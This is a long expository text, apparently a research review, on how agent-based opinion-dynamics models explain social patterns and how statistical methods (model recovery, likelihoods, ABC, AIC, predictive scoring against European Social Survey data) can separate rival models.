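How-possibly explanations can refute claims that something is necessary. In *Not-so-minimal Models*, Casini recounts that Grüne-Yanoff accepts that Schelling's model refutes the claim that segregation requires racism. Argument-exchange models likewise refute the claim that two extreme camps require repulsion. Neither refutation depends on fitting data.

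### What would happen if something changed?

According to Marchionni and Ylikoski, explaining something means knowing what it depends on, and so being able to say correctly what would happen under different conditions. Generating a pattern once shows only that the rules can produce it. To learn what the pattern depends on, modellers have to vary their assumptions systematically.

Kirman and Vriend used a 2001 model of the Marseille fish market to study why buyers stayed loyal to particular sellers, and why prices differed even though the same people met every day. They simulated buyers and sellers who learned from experience, and when both patterns appeared, they said that the model explained them. Marchionni and Ylikoski object that the model varied only one condition, so nobody could tell which of the other assumptions mattered or whether different assumptions would have worked as well.

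A 2005 model by Centola, Willer and Macy does much better as an explanation. In it, a few true believers support a norm that most people privately reject. The others may follow the norm under pressure, and even enforce it, to look sincere. The modellers varied the social network, how much of others' behaviour people could see, and the number and location of the believers. When people saw only their neighbours, a small cluster of believers could make almost everyone conform, but a larger number scattered at random could not. Conformity also failed to spread when everyone was connected to everyone else, or when a few random long-distance ties linked the neighbourhoods. A modeller can therefore say what would happen in the simulation if people learned more about the population as a whole.

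Marchionni and Ylikoski point out that modellers vary assumptions for two reasons. Some assumptions are obviously unrealistic, such as a city laid out as a chessboard, and the modeller hopes that changing them won't affect the outcome. Others, such as who can see whose behaviour, have a counterpart in real life, and these can explain the outcome if varying them within a realistic range changes it.

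A simulation's answer to a what-if question may be correct for the model but wrong for real people. For example, models based on repulsion and models based on argument exchange predict opposite effects of contact between two groups with mild views. Each prediction is correct for its own model, and running either model more times would not show which is correct for a real population. Comparing the predictions still shows researchers where the models disagree, and therefore what evidence to look for.

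### When many mechanisms are an advantage

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that the existence of a second mechanism that produces the same pattern can help, rather than hinder, an explanation based on the first. One of their examples is a lattice gas, in which simulated particles hop around a grid and collide according to simple rules. The particles are nothing like real molecules, yet their average motion closely matches the flow of a real fluid. Batterman and Rice call this a minimal model, and think it explains the flow because a separate argument shows that most molecular details make no difference to the flow. Physicists can sometimes get such an argument from the mathematics of universality.

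If opinion modellers could show that almost any realistic kind of influence leads to two camps, they could explain why such camps form without finding out which kind was at work.

The philosopher Marc Lange raised two main objections to this account in 2015. First, if the lattice gas explains how water flows because both belong to a class of systems with the same large-scale behaviour, then water should equally explain the lattice gas, which seems wrong. Second, the account may be no different from the one Batterman and Rice reject, on which a model explains because it shares the relevant features with its target. Showing that most details are irrelevant also shows which features are relevant, such as conservation of momentum, which the lattice gas and water share.

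Opinion modellers need not worry much about the second objection. They could still ignore the irrelevant details, but they would have to show that real people have the relevant features.

A more practical difficulty is that opinion modellers rarely have the separate argument. Casini notes that the physicists' notion of a minimal model relies on exact mathematical results, which models such as Schelling's lack. Casini and Dardashti (2016), in *How Theoretical Explorations Explain*, make a similar objection using simulations of financial markets. In real markets, extreme price changes are more common than a normal distribution predicts, and large changes tend to cluster. Lux and Marchesi reproduced both facts with simulated traders who switch between trading on their estimate of an asset's value and following market sentiment. Arthur and colleagues reproduced them with traders whose forecasting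 rules evolve by a kind of natural selection.

Lux and Marchesi drew inspiration from physics but did not apply the method physicists use to show that details are irrelevant. Casini and Dardashti add that even if Lux and Marchesi had applied that method, no theory of markets would have supported the result.

One proposed alternative is Bayesian. If several models with very different background assumptions share one factor and all reproduce the pattern, that factor is more likely to explain it. The two market models, for example, share little except that the traders within each differ from one another, so their success makes it more probable that these differences explain the pattern. That probability would fall if a model with identical traders also reproduced the pattern. A second successful model can therefore count for or against an explanation, depending on whether it includes the proposed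 factor.

By this reasoning, the fact that many household rules fit the Anasazi record may strengthen the case that food supply drove the population's rise and fall, even though it weakens the case for any particular rule. But this support is limited. Casini and Dardashti acknowledge that models' background assumptions are rarely independent, that another shared factor could receive just as much support, and that someone still has to show that the artificial system resembles the real one.

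### When two mechanisms fit equally well

Suppose that repulsion and argument exchange both reproduce a country's change from two mild camps to two extreme ones and fit the surveys equally well. The claims a modeller may then make depend on which view of explanation they accept.

| Position | What the modeller can claim |
|---|---|
| Epstein | Both mechanisms are candidate explanations, and evidence about individuals has to decide between them. |
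| Grüne-Yanoff | Neither is a causal explanation. Each may describe a job that something in the population does. |
| Elsenbroich | Either could be a partial causal explanation, if people really do influence each other in that way. |
| Šešelja | Each shows how the split could have happened, and is more informative if the modeller knows the conditions it requires. |
| Marchionni and Ylikoski | Each supports claims about what would happen in its own simulation if something changed. |
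| Batterman and Rice | The choice of mechanism does not matter to the explanation, if a separate argument shows that the differences are irrelevant. |
| Casini and Dardashti | The two fits together support whatever the mechanisms have in common. |

Under the last two positions, the modeller can explain the split without choosing a mechanism. In both repulsion and argument exchange, people's influence on each other depends on how much they already agree. This shared feature might help explain why the population split at all, but a government could not use it to decide whether to pay for citizens' meetings.

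## Which data and statistical comparisons can separate rival models?

To choose between repulsion and argument exchange, researchers need data to which the two models give different probabilities. Opinion histograms often aren't enough, but researchers can add other data, such as repeated interviews with the same people or records of who talked to whom. They then need a way to compare the models using all these data and to find out how often that comparison picks the wrong model.

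### Matching several patterns at once

Ecologists face this problem with small mammals such as voles, whose numbers can rise and fall in cycles. Many mechanisms could cause such cycles, and *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* explains that the cycles alone are usually not enough to identify the right one. Researchers can learn more from how the cycles vary with weather, latitude and types of predator, and from how the animals behave when they are crowded.

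In 2005, the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues set out a general strategy of this kind, called pattern-oriented modelling. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. List several patterns seen in the real system, preferably at different levels, such as individuals, groups and the whole population.
2. Build rival models that are detailed enough for each pattern to appear or fail to appear.
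3. Decide how close a model has to come to each pattern.
4. Run every model with many parameter values and discard the versions that miss a pattern.

Several weak patterns can together rule out most wrong versions of a model. Suppose 30% of the wrong versions match each of five patterns. If the patterns are independent, only about 0.2% of the wrong versions match all five. But if all five patterns depend on the same feature of the model, up to 30% still match them all. An opinion modeller therefore gains little by matching the average, the variance and the number of peaks of a single histogram. It would be better to match the histogram, how often individuals change their answers, and how similar friends' opinions are.

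Liu and Volkening (2026), in *Multi-objective Bayesian inference in an agent-based model of zebrafish patterns*, tested how much several patterns help. Their model simulates how thousands of cells produce a zebrafish's stripes, and it has more than 60 parameters. They ran it with known parameter values, treated the output as data and tried to recover two of the values. Both belong to the rule by which an immature cell becomes a black pigment cell. It does so if

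light-stripe cells in a ring around it > α + β × black cells in that ring.

Here α delays the first black cells, and β sets how strongly existing black cells prevent new ones. The true values were α = 3 and β = 3.5, and the search range for each was 0 to 10.

Liu and Volkening then compared the shapes of the simulated patterns with those in the data. Each comparison, which they call an objective, covered one type of fish at one age, one type of cell and one kind of shape. No single objective identified both parameters. The stripes of a normal fish at the end of the simulation gave a fairly good estimate of β but fitted a wide range of values for α. Mutant fish that lack one type of cell have spots instead of stripes, and their patterns fitted other combinations of values. When Liu and Volkening combined four objectives, only a small region around the true values remained. Eighty objectives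 gave a similar result, so a few well-chosen patterns can be as informative as many.

Liu and Volkening also used the method to choose between rules. Silvery cells in the skin switch between a loose and a dense form. In the original model, a loose cell becomes dense if it has few black cells nearby and either few yellow cells further away or enough yellow cells nearby. Each condition has a threshold, and an extreme threshold switches the condition off. For example, if "enough" means more yellow cells than could fit nearby, no cell can meet that condition, and the rule works as if the condition did not exist. By varying six such thresholds, they searched 81 combinations of rules with 192 objectives. They found clear support for two combinations, the original and a simpler one without the condition about yellow cells nearby.

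The second combination was easy to miss because it disappeared when Liu and Volkening required a closer match to the data, and they had no firm basis for choosing how close the match should be. The method also accepted many poor candidates. When they checked 500 of the accepted parameter combinations by eye, only about 13% produced good patterns in all three types of fish they examined.

Testing every combination of parameter values soon takes too much computation. In *Addressing equifinality in agent-based modeling*, Choi, Crooks and colleagues (2024) instead calibrated in stages a simulation of people walking indoors, using a different outcome at each stage. The outcomes were the number of grid cells each person crossed, the number of people in each cell of a fine grid over time, and the same counts on a coarse grid. They selected parameter combinations that also performed well on test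 data.

These outcomes contain different information. The count in one part of a room stays at ten if ten people stand still there, or if people keep walking through and each one who leaves is replaced, but people cross many more grid cells in the second case. Working in stages can also save a lot of computing. Three parameters with 20 possible values each have 8,000 combinations, but if each outcome depends on only one parameter, three searches of 20 values are enough. But if the outcomes depend on several parameters, a wrong value chosen early can distort the later stages.

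The choice of model may also depend on how researchers score its fit to the data. *Temporal plasticity in habitat selection criteria explains patterns of animal dispersal* compares six scoring methods for a model of how animals settle in new areas. All six favoured the same rules for choosing a habitat, but one favoured a different value for another parameter. That method gives more weight to patterns unrelated to the others and could use only four of the nine patterns. Pass-or-fail scores separated the candidates less well.

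### How often does the right model win?

Before trusting a comparison, researchers can test it on data whose origin they know. This is called model recovery:

1. Simulate many datasets with each candidate model, using plausible parameter values and the same sample size, timing and measurement error as in the real data.
2. Fit every candidate to every dataset.
3. Count how often the model that generated the data wins.

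The following table shows what the result might look like for 100 datasets from each of two models. The numbers are invented.

| Model that generated the data | Bounded confidence wins | Repulsion wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | 90 | 10 |
| Repulsion | 40 | 60 |

The comparison picks the right model 75% of the time, but it is more reliable when it picks repulsion than when it picks bounded confidence. If the two models are equally probable before the real data arrive, a pick of repulsion is right with probability 60/(60 + 10), or 0.86. A pick of bounded confidence is right with probability only 90/(90 + 40), or 0.69, because data from repulsion often look like data from bounded confidence.

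Researchers can make such a table before they collect data and use it to plan the survey. The time between measurements matters. *Bayesian comparison of Langevin dynamics for cell motility from positional observation* (2026) simulated moving cells with four models, kept only the cells' positions and tried to work out which model had produced them. The models became harder to tell apart as the time between recordings increased. Similarly, a survey every two years might fail to separate two opinion models that a monthly survey could.

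Simulated data are also a useful first step in testing opinion models. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) generated 100 artificial datasets with each model before turning to European surveys.

### Comparing likelihoods

If researchers can calculate the probability that each model assigns to the full data, they don't have to choose which patterns to match. Ureña-Carrión, Peixoto and Iñiguez calculate this probability in *Statistical inference of dynamical processes on networks* (2026) for networks in which everyone is in one of two states, such as for or against a reform. They assume that researchers know who is connected to whom and everyone's state at each step.

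Each mechanism gives the probability that a person switches sides when m of their k contacts are on the other side. Researchers can compare two mechanisms by counting, for each combination of m and k, how many people were in that position and how many of them switched.

Suppose a person has ten contacts, and m of them are on the other side. In the voter model, the person switches with probability m/10. In a majority model with some noise, the person switches with probability 0.9 if most contacts are on the other side, 0.1 if most are on the person's own side, and 0.5 if there is a tie. If six contacts are on the other side, the probability is 0.6 in the voter model and 0.9 in the majority model. If nine are, it is 0.9 in both, so observing whether the person switches doesn't help separate the models.

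If the voter model is right, each observation of someone with six contacts on the other side adds an average of

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Ten such observations typically make the data about 22 times as probable under the voter model as under the majority model. A million observations of people with nine contacts on the other side would favour neither.

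Ureña-Carrión and colleagues define "detectability" as the average evidence per observation. They calculated it for six types of mechanism under a wide range of conditions and used simulations to check that low detectability led to wrong choices. The right mechanism was generally easier to identify on sparse networks, where people have few contacts. On a dense network, most people's contacts resemble the population as a whole, so people's situations vary less. Identification was also easier near a phase transition, where a small change in a parameter can turn an epidemic that dies out into one that persists. Watching a population for longer doesn't always help, because in some models people stop changing their opinions once everyone agrees. Ureña-Carrión and colleagues conclude that statistical model selection can fail under common conditions, even with much more complete data than opinion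 researchers usually have.

Data on individuals may also make it possible to separate people's influence on each other from outside influence, which is one of the problems in explaining vote shares. *Simultaneous inference of environmental and interaction forces in collective dynamics* (2026) presents a method that estimates both kinds of influence from individual trajectories. In a test on a simulated population whose opinions changed only through interaction, the method correctly selected a model without outside forces.

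### An opinion model fitted to Reddit

Researchers rarely see opinions directly. In *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces*, Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi (2020) inferred them from online behaviour while testing how people influence each other. They started from Jager and Amblard's repulsion model, which has a threshold u for acceptance and a threshold t for rejection.

The original model has sharp thresholds, so even one interaction at a distance between u and t, where nobody is supposed to react, could make the data impossible. Monti and colleagues therefore replaced each threshold with a gradual change. For interactions in which people move closer together, each possible partner gets the weight

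1/(1 + exp(−8(u − gap))).

The probability that a person takes part is their weight divided by the total weight of everyone active at the time. For interactions in which people move apart, the weight rises as the gap grows beyond t.

Suppose one of two users replies to a comment and moves closer to its author. On a scale from −1 to 1, their opinions differ from the author's by 0.4 and 0.8. If the threshold u is 0.6, the probability that the nearer user is the one who replies is 0.83. If u is 1.2, both users are well within the threshold, and the probability is only 0.51. If the nearer user replies in all ten of ten such cases, the data are about 135 times as probable with u = 0.6 as with u = 1.2.

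In reality, nobody knows the users' opinions or which replies brought people closer together. Monti and colleagues estimated both, using the forums in which people posted as further evidence of their opinions:

1. Guess each user's starting opinion and the range of opinions that each forum attracts.
2. For each reply in the first period, estimate the probability that it brought the person closer rather than pushing them away.
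3. Adjust the guesses to make the observed replies and posts more probable.
4. Update the opinions by Jager and Amblard's rule and move on to the next period.
5. Repeat the procedure with different thresholds and compare the likelihoods.

Monti and colleagues first tested this on simulated data from four scenarios, with thresholds taken from Jager and Amblard. The "high acceptance" scenario leads to consensus, "high contrast" to opposing camps, "non-commitment" to scattered opinions and "balanced" to a few clusters. They generated eight datasets for each scenario, with 30 people and ten time steps, and fitted all four scenarios to each dataset.

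The true scenario almost always had the highest likelihood. The results were slightly less reliable for the high-acceptance scenario, because opinions become hard to tell apart as they approach consensus. The average error in the estimated starting opinions was 0.34 there, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 in the other scenarios.

Monti and colleagues then applied the method to political discussion on Reddit from 2008 to 2017. They studied 375 frequent users, with about 90,000 replies and 144,000 records of posting in particular forums. High acceptance and non-commitment fitted best, and high contrast fitted worst by far. They concluded that the backfire effect, another name for repulsion, is negligible among active participants in Reddit's political conversation.

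This is weaker evidence against repulsion than it seems. Monti and colleagues set the strength of influence so low that one reply narrows a gap in opinion by a thousandth or widens it by a ten-thousandth. The average user wrote about 240 replies. Even if all of them had pushed the user away from the same person, the gap would have grown by only 2.4%. The comparison must therefore depend mostly on who replied to whom, and much less on how people's opinions changed afterwards. The sample also includes only people who posted regularly for at least half of the ten years, so it leaves out anyone whom hostile replies drove away early.

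Some of the estimated opinions look wrong too. Monti and colleagues placed a forum for Donald Trump's supporters at 1. The method then placed r/progressive at 0.99, close to the Trump forum, and r/Conservative at −1, close to a forum for Bernie Sanders's supporters at −0.89. But users' posts tended to get better scores in forums close to their estimated opinions, and the method had not used those scores. The correlation between score and distance was weak, at −0.13, but it suggests that the estimates contain some real information.

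### When nobody can calculate the likelihood

For many agent-based models, calculating the likelihood is impractical because countless sequences of meetings could have led to the same survey results. Approximate Bayesian computation replaces the calculation with simulations:

1. Pick one of the models at random, according to how probable each was beforehand.
2. Draw its parameter values from the range considered plausible.
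3. Run the model and calculate summary statistics, such as the average opinion and the variance.
4. Keep the run if its statistics are close enough to those of the real data.
5. Repeat this many times. The share of the kept runs that came from a model is the estimate of its probability.

The weak point of using approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) to compare models is the choice of summary statistics. If the statistics leave out relevant information, ABC can fail to find the true model even with unlimited data and computing power, according to *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (2011).

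Suppose a survey counts how often each person changes their answer in a year. In model A, everyone changes at the same constant rate. In model B, each change makes another more likely, as in the contagion explanation of accidents. Suppose also that A is right and that people change their answers once a year on average. A researcher compares the models using this average as the only summary statistic. Before the survey, the researcher considered any average from 0 to 10 equally plausible under A, and any average from 0 to 2 equally plausible under B.

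The researcher runs each model 50,000 times and keeps the runs with an average between 0.95 and 1.05. With a large simulated population, about 500 runs of A and 2,500 of B are kept. Model B therefore gets a probability of 0.83, although it is wrong. Surveying more people would not help, because the average would still be about 1, which both models can produce.

In this case, we can distinguish the models in a large survey by also comparing the variance, which is 1 under A and 2 under B when the average is 1. A summary statistic is useful for choosing between models if the wrong model cannot reproduce its observed value. A statistic that gives a good estimate of a parameter may be useless for this purpose. Here, the average is all we need to estimate the rate in model A, but both models can reproduce it.

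Researchers can test different summary statistics on simulated data to see how often each leads to the wrong model. *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice* (2011) describes how Walsh and Raftery did this in 2005 for models of points scattered in space.

*Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015) discusses another remedy, which is to use estimates of the models' probabilities as the summary statistics. The exact probabilities given the full data would contain everything relevant to the choice, and with two models they would reduce to a single number. Nobody can calculate them for these models, but researchers can learn to estimate them from a first round of simulations and then use the estimates as summary statistics in a second. This can combine many weak clues, but it cannot recover information missing from the data used in the first round.

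*Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* recommends using the method for exploration and not relying on its estimated probabilities. That still seems sensible unless a recovery test with the same summary statistics has shown that the method reliably identifies the model that generated the data.

### Flexibility and prediction

A more flexible model can fit better just by following the noise in the data. A common correction is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

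AIC = 2 × number of fitted parameters − 2 × log-likelihood at the best fit.

Researchers can choose the model with the lowest AIC, which an extra parameter lowers only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. They can also fit the models to part of the data and compare how well each model predicts the rest. Bayesian comparisons already penalize flexibility, if researchers can carry them out properly.

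Nardini and Gevertz (2026), in *Spatial Model Selection and Uncertainty Quantification*, tested AIC and prediction on models of cells closing a wound. They used four agent-based models, which differed in whether moving cells pulled their neighbours along and whether cells took time to become active. Each had an averaged version, an equation for cell density that does not track individual cells. They generated eight artificial datasets with the agent-based models and fitted all eight models to each dataset.

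In Nardini and Gevertz's comparison, AIC never selected the agent-based model that had generated the data, and for six of the eight datasets it selected the averaged version of that model. When they fitted the candidates to the first four time points and predicted the fifth, the true model predicted best for one dataset and its averaged version for five. They think AIC favored the averaged versions because random variation in the agent-based models adds to their error, while AIC's penalty depends only on the number of parameters.

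An averaged version of the right model is still a fairly good answer for someone who wants to know the mechanism, since it makes the same assumptions about pulling and delay. The fifth dataset is more worrying, because cells in that simulation did pull their neighbours, but the averaged models with and without pulling had the same error. The model without pulling had one fewer parameter, so its AIC was two points lower. Selecting by AIC also gave the wrong mechanism for the seventh dataset, where the chosen model included pulling but no cells had pulled.

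If AIC favours an opinion model without repulsion, repulsion may still be present but have had little effect on the surveys so far, perhaps because hostile groups rarely met.

Researchers can make the prediction test more demanding by choosing carefully which data to hold back. To compare repulsion with argument exchange, for example, they could fit both models to years when the two camps had little contact, then use both to predict a year when contact increased.

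### What the comparison leaves out

All these methods compare only the models that researchers supply. Monti and colleagues' four scenarios, for example, are all versions of the repulsion model. Even if Reddit users were really exchanging arguments, one of the four would still have come first. This problem is hard to avoid. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* that any agent-based model of a complex system probably misrepresents it to some extent.

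Researchers can reduce the risk by adding a row to the recovery table for data generated by argument exchange but fitted only with bounded confidence and repulsion. If repulsion wins most of the time in that row, a win for repulsion on real data could just as well indicate argument exchange. This check covers only alternatives that someone has already thought of. Researchers should also check whether the winning model reproduces patterns not used in the comparison, because even the best candidate may fit them badly.

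None of these methods can separate observationally equivalent models, such as Pólya's urn and its rival with local biases. The likelihood ratio for those two is 1 for every possible record of votes. Approximate Bayesian computation would keep equal shares of runs from both, apart from random variation, and both would predict held-back votes equally well. AIC could still favour one of two equivalent models because it has fewer parameters, but that would not be evidence about how people vote.

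## What happens when opinion models are tested on real surveys?

Modellers usually test an opinion model against surveys by adjusting it until it produces a distribution like the observed one. Much less often, they calibrate it on earlier surveys and then predict a later one. Carpentras (2025) complains in *Mass Validation of Opinion Dynamics Models* that even supposedly realistic models have often only been fitted to data, or tested at a single point in time.

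### Matching survey distributions

In *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023) tried to match 1,235 distributions from the European Social Survey. These came from seven questions about trust in institutions, asked in different countries and years. Gestefeld and Lorenz argue that people form such trust by exchanging experiences and opinions, which would make it a suitable subject for a model of social influence.

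In their model, random pairs of people interact, and opinions change in three ways. People respond to what they hear, they respond less to views far from their own (motivated cognition), and they sometimes change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone else. Lorenz, Neumann and Schröder, in *Individual attitude change and societal dynamics*, had already combined these processes. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) gives the formula for their model. Leaving out a few factors, such as the credibility of the source, someone with attitude a who hears a message m changes in proportion to

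(m − ρa) × λᵏ/(λᵏ + |m − a|ᵏ).

Attitudes run from negative to positive, with 0 as neutral. If ρ = 1, the first part is m − a, and people move towards the message. If ρ = 0, it is just m, so any positive message makes people more positive, as in directional updating. The second part is motivated cognition. With λ = 2 and k = 2, a message keeps 80% of its influence at a distance of 1 and 20% at a distance of 4. With k = 20, it keeps almost all of its influence at 1 and almost none at 4, which is nearly the same as bounded confidence with a bound of 2.

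Gestefeld and Lorenz could closely reproduce most of the 1,235 distributions only by including motivated cognition in their model. The model did worse on people with extreme or neutral attitudes, which may have as much to do with how people answer surveys as with how they influence each other. In *Decomposing attitude distributions to characterize attitude polarization in Europe*, Gestefeld, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) suggest that some people choose the midpoint on principle, or because they know or care little about the subject.

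A close match is weak evidence for a theory of influence, because a description without one can also match closely. In the same 2022 work, Gestefeld and colleagues described 4,155 survey distributions as mixtures made up of five groups, with three fixed at 0, 5 and 10 and two groups of moderates spread around points on either side of 5. The description includes no interaction between people, yet it fitted with an average R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. A histogram with eleven answers contains only ten independent numbers, so a few adjustable parameters can fit it closely.

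The model of Lorenz and colleagues is also flexible enough to produce consensus, several clusters, two camps or a move to the extremes, depending on λ, k and ρ. In *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022), Banisch and Shamon compared a rival model, based on argument exchange, with the opinions of 1,078 people on six ways of generating electricity. From the model's behaviour, they expected it to fit opinions well on every method except gas power, on which opinions were neutral on average but broadly spread.

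### What individual changes add

Gestefeld and Lorenz therefore also calibrated the model to more informative data, the individual changes recorded by the Swiss Household Panel, which asks the same people every year how much they trust the government. They matched simulated agents to real respondents and found a high level of agreement. Motivated cognition again mattered, and the model again had trouble with extreme and neutral attitudes.

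Matching panel data is a harder test for an opinion model than matching a histogram, because a panel survey tracks individuals and so records when people swap answers, even though the swaps leave the histogram unchanged. For a question with eleven answers, a table of how people move from each answer to every other contains 110 independent probabilities, while a histogram contains ten independent proportions.

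Individual changes still don't show what caused them. Starnini and colleagues consider panel surveys of little use for validating rules of influence, because they typically contain no information about respondents' social networks or contacts. Someone who moves from 4 to 6 may have talked to a friend, watched the news or answered carelessly one year. A model with random opinion changes can fit that move whatever the cause. High agreement between model and survey is also easier to reach if most people give similar answers from year to year, so it would help to know how much better the model does than a prediction that nobody changes.

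### Scoring a prediction

*Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026), by Samuel Moor-Smith and Dino Carpentras, centres on that comparison, but for whole distributions rather than individuals. They tested four models. The Deffuant and Hegselmann-Krause models are both based on bounded confidence, and the other two include more psychology.

One is the model by Duggins (2017), in *A Psychologically-Motivated Model of Opinion Change with Applications to American Politics*. Each agent talks to everyone within a certain distance, called their social reach, and people may misstate their views to fit in or stand out. On a scale from 0 to 100, a listener with intolerance t gives an expressed opinion the weight

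1 − t × gap/50.

In Duggins's model with t = 0.8, an opinion 30 points from the listener's has a weight of 0.52 and attracts the listener, while one 80 points away has a weight of −0.28 and repels them. People with strong opinions also change less. Duggins reported that the simulated opinions reproduced two datasets on Americans' political views.

The fourth model, from *Deriving An Opinion Dynamics Model From Experimental Data*, is based on an experiment in which participants reported their opinions before and after a social interaction. *Opinion dynamics simulation from real world data*, which appears to be the model's code, lists three effects: people move towards the other person's opinion, occasionally flip from agreeing to disagreeing while staying just as certain, and fluctuate at random.

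Moor-Smith and Carpentras measured errors by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one histogram into the other. Movement here is the share of people moved times how far they move. If a model puts 10% of people at 7 when they are really at 8, the distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If it puts them at 2, the distance is 0.6. The sum of squared differences between the histograms' bars would be the same in both cases, since it ignores how far apart the answers are. Moor-Smith and Carpentras rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, which divides these distances by ten.

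An error of 0.02 means little by itself, so they compared each model with a null model that predicts no change. The score is

V = 1 − E(model)/E(no change),

where E is the total error over all the surveys predicted. A perfect model scores 1 and the null model scores 0. If opinions shift by 0.03 between two surveys and a model's prediction is off by 0.024, it scores 0.2. If it is off by 0.045, it scores −0.5, and anyone who wanted a forecast would have done better to copy the last survey. Every prediction starts from the real previous survey, so a model does not pay twice for an early mistake.

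### When the right model loses

Before using real data, Moor-Smith and Carpentras checked whether the procedure works when the model is right. They generated 100 datasets from each of the four models, using random parameter values. Each dataset had 1,000 agents and ten points in time. They first reran the model that generated the data, with its true parameter values, and scored it.

The Hegselmann-Krause model beat the null model even when opinions had hardly moved, while the experimentally derived model did so only when opinions had moved much more. The Duggins model did worse than the null model in 72% of runs, even though its rules and parameter values were correct.

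The true model can score badly because the score compares one random run with another. In an example from Moor-Smith and Carpentras, only one pair of people meets between two surveys. The null model is wrong about that pair. The true model will probably pick a different pair, and so be wrong about both pairs. If the two pairs move equally far in different parts of the scale, the true model has twice the null model's error and scores −1.

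A correct model that includes randomness can beat the no-change prediction on average only if the predictable change is large enough. As a rough calculation, suppose the whole distribution shifts between surveys by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. The no-change prediction is off by 0.80s on average. The correct model draws its own independent random shift, so it is off by 1.13s on average and scores 1 − 1.13/0.80, or about −0.41. If every shift also had a predictable part of 3s, the correct model would score about 0.62.

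The Duggins model is at a disadvantage because it produces little opinion change and its results vary widely between runs. Moor-Smith and Carpentras used Duggins's own parameter ranges, which limit change by preserving a diversity of opinions. The parameters are also only averages and spreads, from which the program draws every agent's intolerance, conformity and other traits afresh in each run. Duggins had studied single runs as case studies, partly because starting conditions varied so much. That is a fair way to show what a model can do, but it hid how much the runs differ.

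Next, Moor-Smith and Carpentras withheld the true parameter values. They used a search algorithm to calibrate each model on the first five points in time, then validated it on the remaining five. Where opinions had changed a lot, the calibrated models scored about as well as models with the true values. The search may still not have found those values. Moor-Smith and Carpentras note that different values can produce the same dynamics, and V measures only how good the predictions are.

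They also added random noise to the simulated opinions, to imitate a world that only partly follows the model. The Deffuant, Hegselmann-Krause and experimentally derived models still worked with a little noise, but their scores fell towards zero as the noise increased.

### Six questions from the European Social Survey

For the test on real data, Moor-Smith and Carpentras used the eleven rounds of the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2024 and the eleven countries that had followed the standard procedure throughout. Most answers barely changed between rounds. They kept only questions for which the distances between successive rounds added up to at least 0.3. Over ten intervals, that is an average of 0.03 per interval, or 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

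From these they chose three political and three non-political cases:

- attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom
- trust in the United Nations in Slovenia
- satisfaction with democracy in Finland
- trust in other people in Hungary
- happiness in Portugal
- religious belief in Portugal

All four models scored around zero in all six cases, and none consistently beat the null model. Moor-Smith and Carpentras concluded that real-world dynamics appear to be "completely incompatible" with those of the models they tested.

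### Freezing

The researchers found that the calibration search had mostly chosen parameter values that stopped the models from changing opinions, which they call freezing. This had already happened with simulated data when there was too little change or too much noise, and each model could freeze in its own way.

| Model | Settings that stop opinions changing | What they would mean if taken literally |
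|---|---|---|
| Deffuant | Almost no meetings between surveys, or a confidence bound near zero | People hardly ever talk, or listen only to those who already agree with them |
| Hegselmann-Krause | A confidence bound near zero | People listen only to those who already agree with them |
| Experimentally derived | Almost no meetings between surveys | People hardly ever talk |
| Duggins | An average social reach of zero | People have nobody to talk to |

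This is another case of equifinality, but here the models share a failure. They all predict next year's histogram equally well by copying this year's, and the Deffuant model can do so in two ways. A researcher who saw only the calibrated confidence bound might report that Europeans are extremely closed-minded, while one who saw only the calibrated number of meetings between agents might report that they never discuss politics. Citizens' meetings would be pointless in the first case but could change many minds in the second. Neither conclusion has any support, because the search chose these values only to stop the model from making its predictions worse.

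The exact value of a frozen parameter may be meaningless too. If whole-number survey answers go into the Deffuant model unchanged, any two people who disagree are at least one point apart. Every confidence bound below one point then gives the same prediction.

A frozen model is also wrong about individuals, because it implies that nobody changes their mind, and panel surveys show that people often do. Data like those from the Swiss Household Panel would therefore rule out the frozen versions, even though these versions match the histograms as well as any others.

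### What the failure says about social influence

Moor-Smith and Carpentras argue that answers to the six questions had changed enough for the procedure to detect the right dynamics if one of the models had contained them. This is convincing for the two bounded-confidence models, which did well on simulated data with much less change, but not for the Duggins model, which usually lost to the null model even when it was the true model. The experimentally derived model lies somewhere in between. Moor-Smith and Carpentras acknowledge that their score favours models that give nearly the same result every time, and hope for a method that allows for several possible outcomes. One option would be to score the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes, as a likelihood does.

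Part of the Deffuant model's failure arises because meetings in the model never change the population's average opinion. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their averages. Suppose that satisfaction with democracy falls because 10% of people move from 6 to 3. The average drops by 0.3 points, and the no-change prediction is off by exactly 0.3. Any prediction from the Deffuant model keeps the old average, so it is off by at least 0.3. Whenever opinions shift in only one direction, no parameter values can give the model a score above zero, and it can at best match the no-change prediction by freezing.

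A test of this kind rejects the Deffuant model as a full account of why opinions change. It does not show that people ignore the confidence bound when they talk to each other, because something else may have moved the average. For example, in the 2022 analysis by Gestefeld and colleagues, the share of Hungarian respondents with moderately negative views of immigration's effect on the country's culture grew from 36% in 2014 to 53% in 2016. The 2015 migrant crisis and the government's campaign against immigration came between the two surveys. None of the four models can represent such events, although Hungarians may well have influenced each other's reactions to the crisis.

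If most large changes come from events like this, even a correct model of social influence would score about zero. A simple forecast with no theory of influence, such as one that continues the recent trend, would have been a useful comparison. If it had beaten the null model, that would have shown that the opinion models missed some predictable change. If it had also failed, the changes may have been mostly unpredictable from earlier survey rounds.

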